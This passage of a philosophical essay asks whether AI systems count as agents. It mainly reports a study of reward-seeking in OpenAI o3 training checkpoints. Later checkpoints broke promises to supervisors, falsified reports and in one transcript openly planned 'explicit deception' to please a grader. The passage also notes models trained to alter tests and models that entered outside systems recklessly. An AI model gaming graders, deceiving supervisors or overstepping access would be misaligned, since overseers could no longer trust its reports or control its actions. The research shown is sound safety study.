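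Levin's definitions lead to a clearer answer than the one he gives. They require a system to persist toward a goal and to be able to reach it from different starting points, and a thermostat already qualifies. An AI system that uses tools and tries a second repair when the first one fails meets these requirements easily. It also meets William James's definition of intelligence, which *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) adopts. A base model is harder to classify, because its text can describe many goals while the model pursues none of them beyond the next token.

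Engineers can change a language model by altering its parameters, giving it a standing instruction, training it with rewards or presenting an argument. Presenting an argument often takes the least effort, which would oddly put a chatbot at the human end of Levin's scale of persuadability, well above a pigeon. Levin does not draw this conclusion, and it would be a weak one. A language model takes text as input and learned from text in which people respond to reasons, so we should expect it to respond to reasons too, whatever other abilities it has or lacks. The scale is still useful for deciding how to steer the model.

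The cognitive light cone, which measures the goals a system pursues, is more informative here. Pezzulo and Levin mention a person who works to stabilise world food prices over the next century. A chatbot can write a plan for that in a few seconds, but that doesn't mean it pursues the goal. A coding system that works on a fault for a day has a goal that lasts a day and covers the files its tools can reach. After that, it has no goal until someone assigns another.

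Pezzulo and Levin name five design principles of life and contrast them with current AI. The table compares a typical tool-using system with each principle.

| Principle | In an organism | In a tool-using AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy at many scales | Cells keep themselves in order inside organs that do the same | The parameters maintain nothing, and only the whole system works toward a goal |
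| Growth from active parts | An embryo assembles itself from cells | Engineers design the model and build the computers |
| Continual rebuilding of abilities | A newt with oversized cells builds a normal kidney tubule from fewer of them | The parameters usually stay fixed, but the system can write notes and new programs |
| Use of physical constraints | The shape and stiffness of a limb help it move | The same software can run on different machines |
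| Signals everywhere, with control from goals | Cells share signals that guide them toward an anatomical goal | Text passes between model and tools, and the user's request guides each step |

The last principle is the closest match. A coding system can work around a missing tool, but its own parts don't reorganise the way living tissue can. The clearest example is in newts, whose kidney tubules normally have eight to ten cells in cross-section. When experimenters make the cells enormous, a single one bends round to form the tube. Pezzulo and Levin also describe tadpoles with eyes on their tails that can learn from what they see, even though their optic nerves reach the spinal cord instead of the brain.

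These are principles for building robust and adaptable systems, so an AI system that lacks them could still be an agent. Pezzulo and Levin present them as a route to better machines, and disclose that a company hoping to work in bio-inspired AI funds research in Levin's laboratory. Their strongest point about current systems is their claim that organisms set new goals as well as solving the problems they already have. A coding system routinely sets its own subgoals, but the user supplies the overall goal.

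### Automata that converse

Barandiaran and Almendros borrow the phrase "mode of existence" from Simondon's title and ask what a language model is if it is not an agent. They answer that it is an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can converse without having purposes of its own. They also call it a "library-that-talks".

They reach this view by applying the three conditions that Barandiaran had earlier helped to formulate. A language model fails individuality because people build and maintain it, and its own activity neither produces nor affects it. It is also unclear what the individual would be. It could be the stored parameters, the text in progress or the hardware, though the hardware runs the same way whatever the text is about. The model fails normativity because its measure of error comes from outside and nothing is at stake for it. It meets interactional asymmetry only in part.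 A chatbot reacts to prompts, but a system that rereads its own output, plans and uses tools does more to shape what happens next.

Instead of purpose, they attribute two weaker properties to a model's output. It is purpose-structured because the model learned from texts people wrote for purposes, and purpose-bounded because later training keeps it within limits people find acceptable. They accept that a person and a machine can carry out the same task, such as adding up a bill, but say that only the person performs an action.

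Some of their evidence is out of date. They write that language models never notice a mistake unless prompted to look for it, and that errors can accumulate disastrously when no person is watching. If each step of a job succeeds 98 per cent of the time and any error ruins the job, a 50-step job does succeed only 36 per cent of the time. But tool-using systems now finish long jobs, partly because they can recover from many errors. They read an error message, undo the change and try again, without waiting for a person to point out the mistake.

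Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the message indicates a failure only because a person wanted the calendar to work. This is true, and would remain true if the system performed better. Better performance also wouldn't answer their point about individuality, because a system that finishes a week's work still does nothing to produce its own chips or parameters. Their verdict therefore depends on organizational closure, the requirement that an agent produce itself. Anyone who doubts this requirement can accept their description of the machine and still call it an agent.

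Birhane and McGann (2024) argue for a similar conclusion about language in *Large Models of What?*, holding that human language requires a body, participation in a shared activity and precariousness, and that language models have none of these. They compare the models to an airliner, from which we can learn little about how a hummingbird flies. Since both do fly, the comparison supports the claim that people and language models work differently but leaves open whether both use language. Birhane and McGann answer that using language means managing tensions between people who have something to lose. On that view, a chatbot that negotiates a refund is not using language as the customer is, because of the two only the customer can lose money.

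Barandiaran and Almendros think the lack of autonomy may even be an advantage. A system that could create its own norms might accept people's commands, but it would also be "open to revolt", like Simondon's slave. But even without creating any norms, a trained model might act against its makers' wishes if training gave it a goal they did not intend.

### Changing a model's beliefs to find its goals

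If a company wants its model to be honest and the grader gives high scores for honesty, a model that aims at what the company wants will behave the same way as one that aims at high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a belief is information the model uses when it answers and acts.

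Højmark and colleagues trained copies of the model on roughly 9,200 invented documents each, including memos, news articles and blog posts. They did this rather than state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader and some other party preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences. One copy learned, for example, that the grader liked double quotation marks in program code and users liked single ones, while another learned the reverse.

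They gave the two parties opposite wishes because earlier trials with one party had failed. If a model reads only that the grader likes double quotation marks, it may infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users. With the wishes opposed, it has to side with one party. Let R₁ be the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and R₂ the share when the other party does. Then

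gap = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)],

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly pointed to the party each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

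They then examined four stages in the training of OpenAI's model o3, all from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The model's preferences changed much less when the conflict was between two of the others, so training had not just made it more responsive to anything it read about somebody's wishes.

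Quotation marks matter little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other condition swapped these preferences.

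| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

This experiment provides more evidence about goals than a free-energy description does. If the late version breaks its promise, an analyst using active inference could explain this by attributing to it a preference for finished tasks, for high scores or for pleasing leaders who care only about results. As with the three heating controllers, the behaviour alone does not show which description is right.

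Højmark and colleagues set the model's beliefs, which left fewer preferences that could explain its behavior. A model that cared only about finishing tasks should have broken its promise about equally often in both conditions. One that followed the leadership should have broken it more often when the grader rewarded honesty. The late version broke it less often in that condition, which neither preference explains. An analyst could still describe this result in terms of free energy, but would need the intervention to know which preference to include.

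Changing a system's belief and seeing its behaviour change does not prove agency. Someone who warms a thermostat's sensor with a hand also gives it a false "belief", and the heating goes off. But the thermostat has only one reading and one response, which its designer connected, whereas no designer connected an invented memo about graders to a decision about a promise. The late version had to work out what general information about the grader's rewards implied for that decision. This is good evidence of a goal in the sense that matters for prediction, but it is not evidence either way about whether the model feels anything.

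The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents also produces a new model and may have had side effects. In the early version, for instance, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Differences between the documents about each party might bias the size of a gap, but they cannot explain why the gap grew, because every version was trained on the same documents. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

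Further support comes from models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on tasks they could pass by altering the tests. In one model, a measure of siding with the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and in another from 2 to 15. None of the documents mentioned altering tests, so the training seems to have taught something broader than a single tactic.

These results fit neither side of Simondon's contrast between machines, which work by forms their builders gave them, and living beings, which can acquire new ends. The model breaks promises for a grader because of a training process that people designed, but nobody at OpenAI intended that result. The model also did not create that end to cope with a difficulty of its own.

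### What the label changes

Whether a system's goals are its own matters little to the harm it can do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they want. The warning applies whether a machine has purposes of its own or only behaves as if it did. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had entered real outside systems during tests because they pursued their tasks recklessly. The risk to the owners of those systems did not depend on whether the models were agents or automata.

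Reward-seeking shows why it still matters what kind of goal a model has. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that aims at approval may behave well whenever it expects someone to check, but that nobody can say what it will do when there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool. Further training may teach it only what the grader rewards in one more situation. This risk is hard to describe without referring to the model's goals, and engineers will miss it if they assume the model has the goals its makers intended.

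Responsibility seems to require more than pursuing a goal. Barandiaran and Almendros think that calling language models agents misplaces people's own agency and responsibility. In the promise experiment, people chose the grader, the tasks and the lack of safety training, so it would be absurd for them to blame only the model. But calling the model an agent doesn't imply that only the model is to blame, since an employer can be liable for what an employee does even though the employee is also an agent.

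It is less clear whether the model could share any of the blame. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript, chosen as a striking example, in which the late version called its plan "explicit deception" in its written reasoning and then carried it out. A system that can identify a norm and break it meets one requirement for responsibility. People also expect a responsible person to answer for an act afterwards and to have something to lose by it. A coding system that keeps no memory of the job can't answer for it afterwards, and on the enactivist view no present system has anything to lose.

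Moral standing, or whether a system's treatment matters for its own sake, may depend even more on the ground. Birhane and McGann observe that coherent speech has always been a strong sign that people have duties toward the speaker, although its absence never showed that they had none. Chatbots have made this sign much less reliable. Birhane and McGann worry that people who get used to dismissing fluent speakers as machines may start to dismiss other people too. Levin fears a different mistake, because people have long used the thought that "they are not like us" to excuse cruelty.

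Both dangers are real, but recognising them doesn't settle how to treat a particular system. Goal-directed behaviour is too common to be enough for moral standing, since even a thermostat has it. Precariousness would explain how something can go badly for a system, but it would also give moral standing to every bacterium, which few people accept. Many philosophers think moral standing depends on the capacity to feel, which neither free energy nor the size of a system's goals measures. Switching off a coding system halfway through a job stops it from reaching a goal, but these frameworks can't establish whether that is bad for the system as well as for the user.
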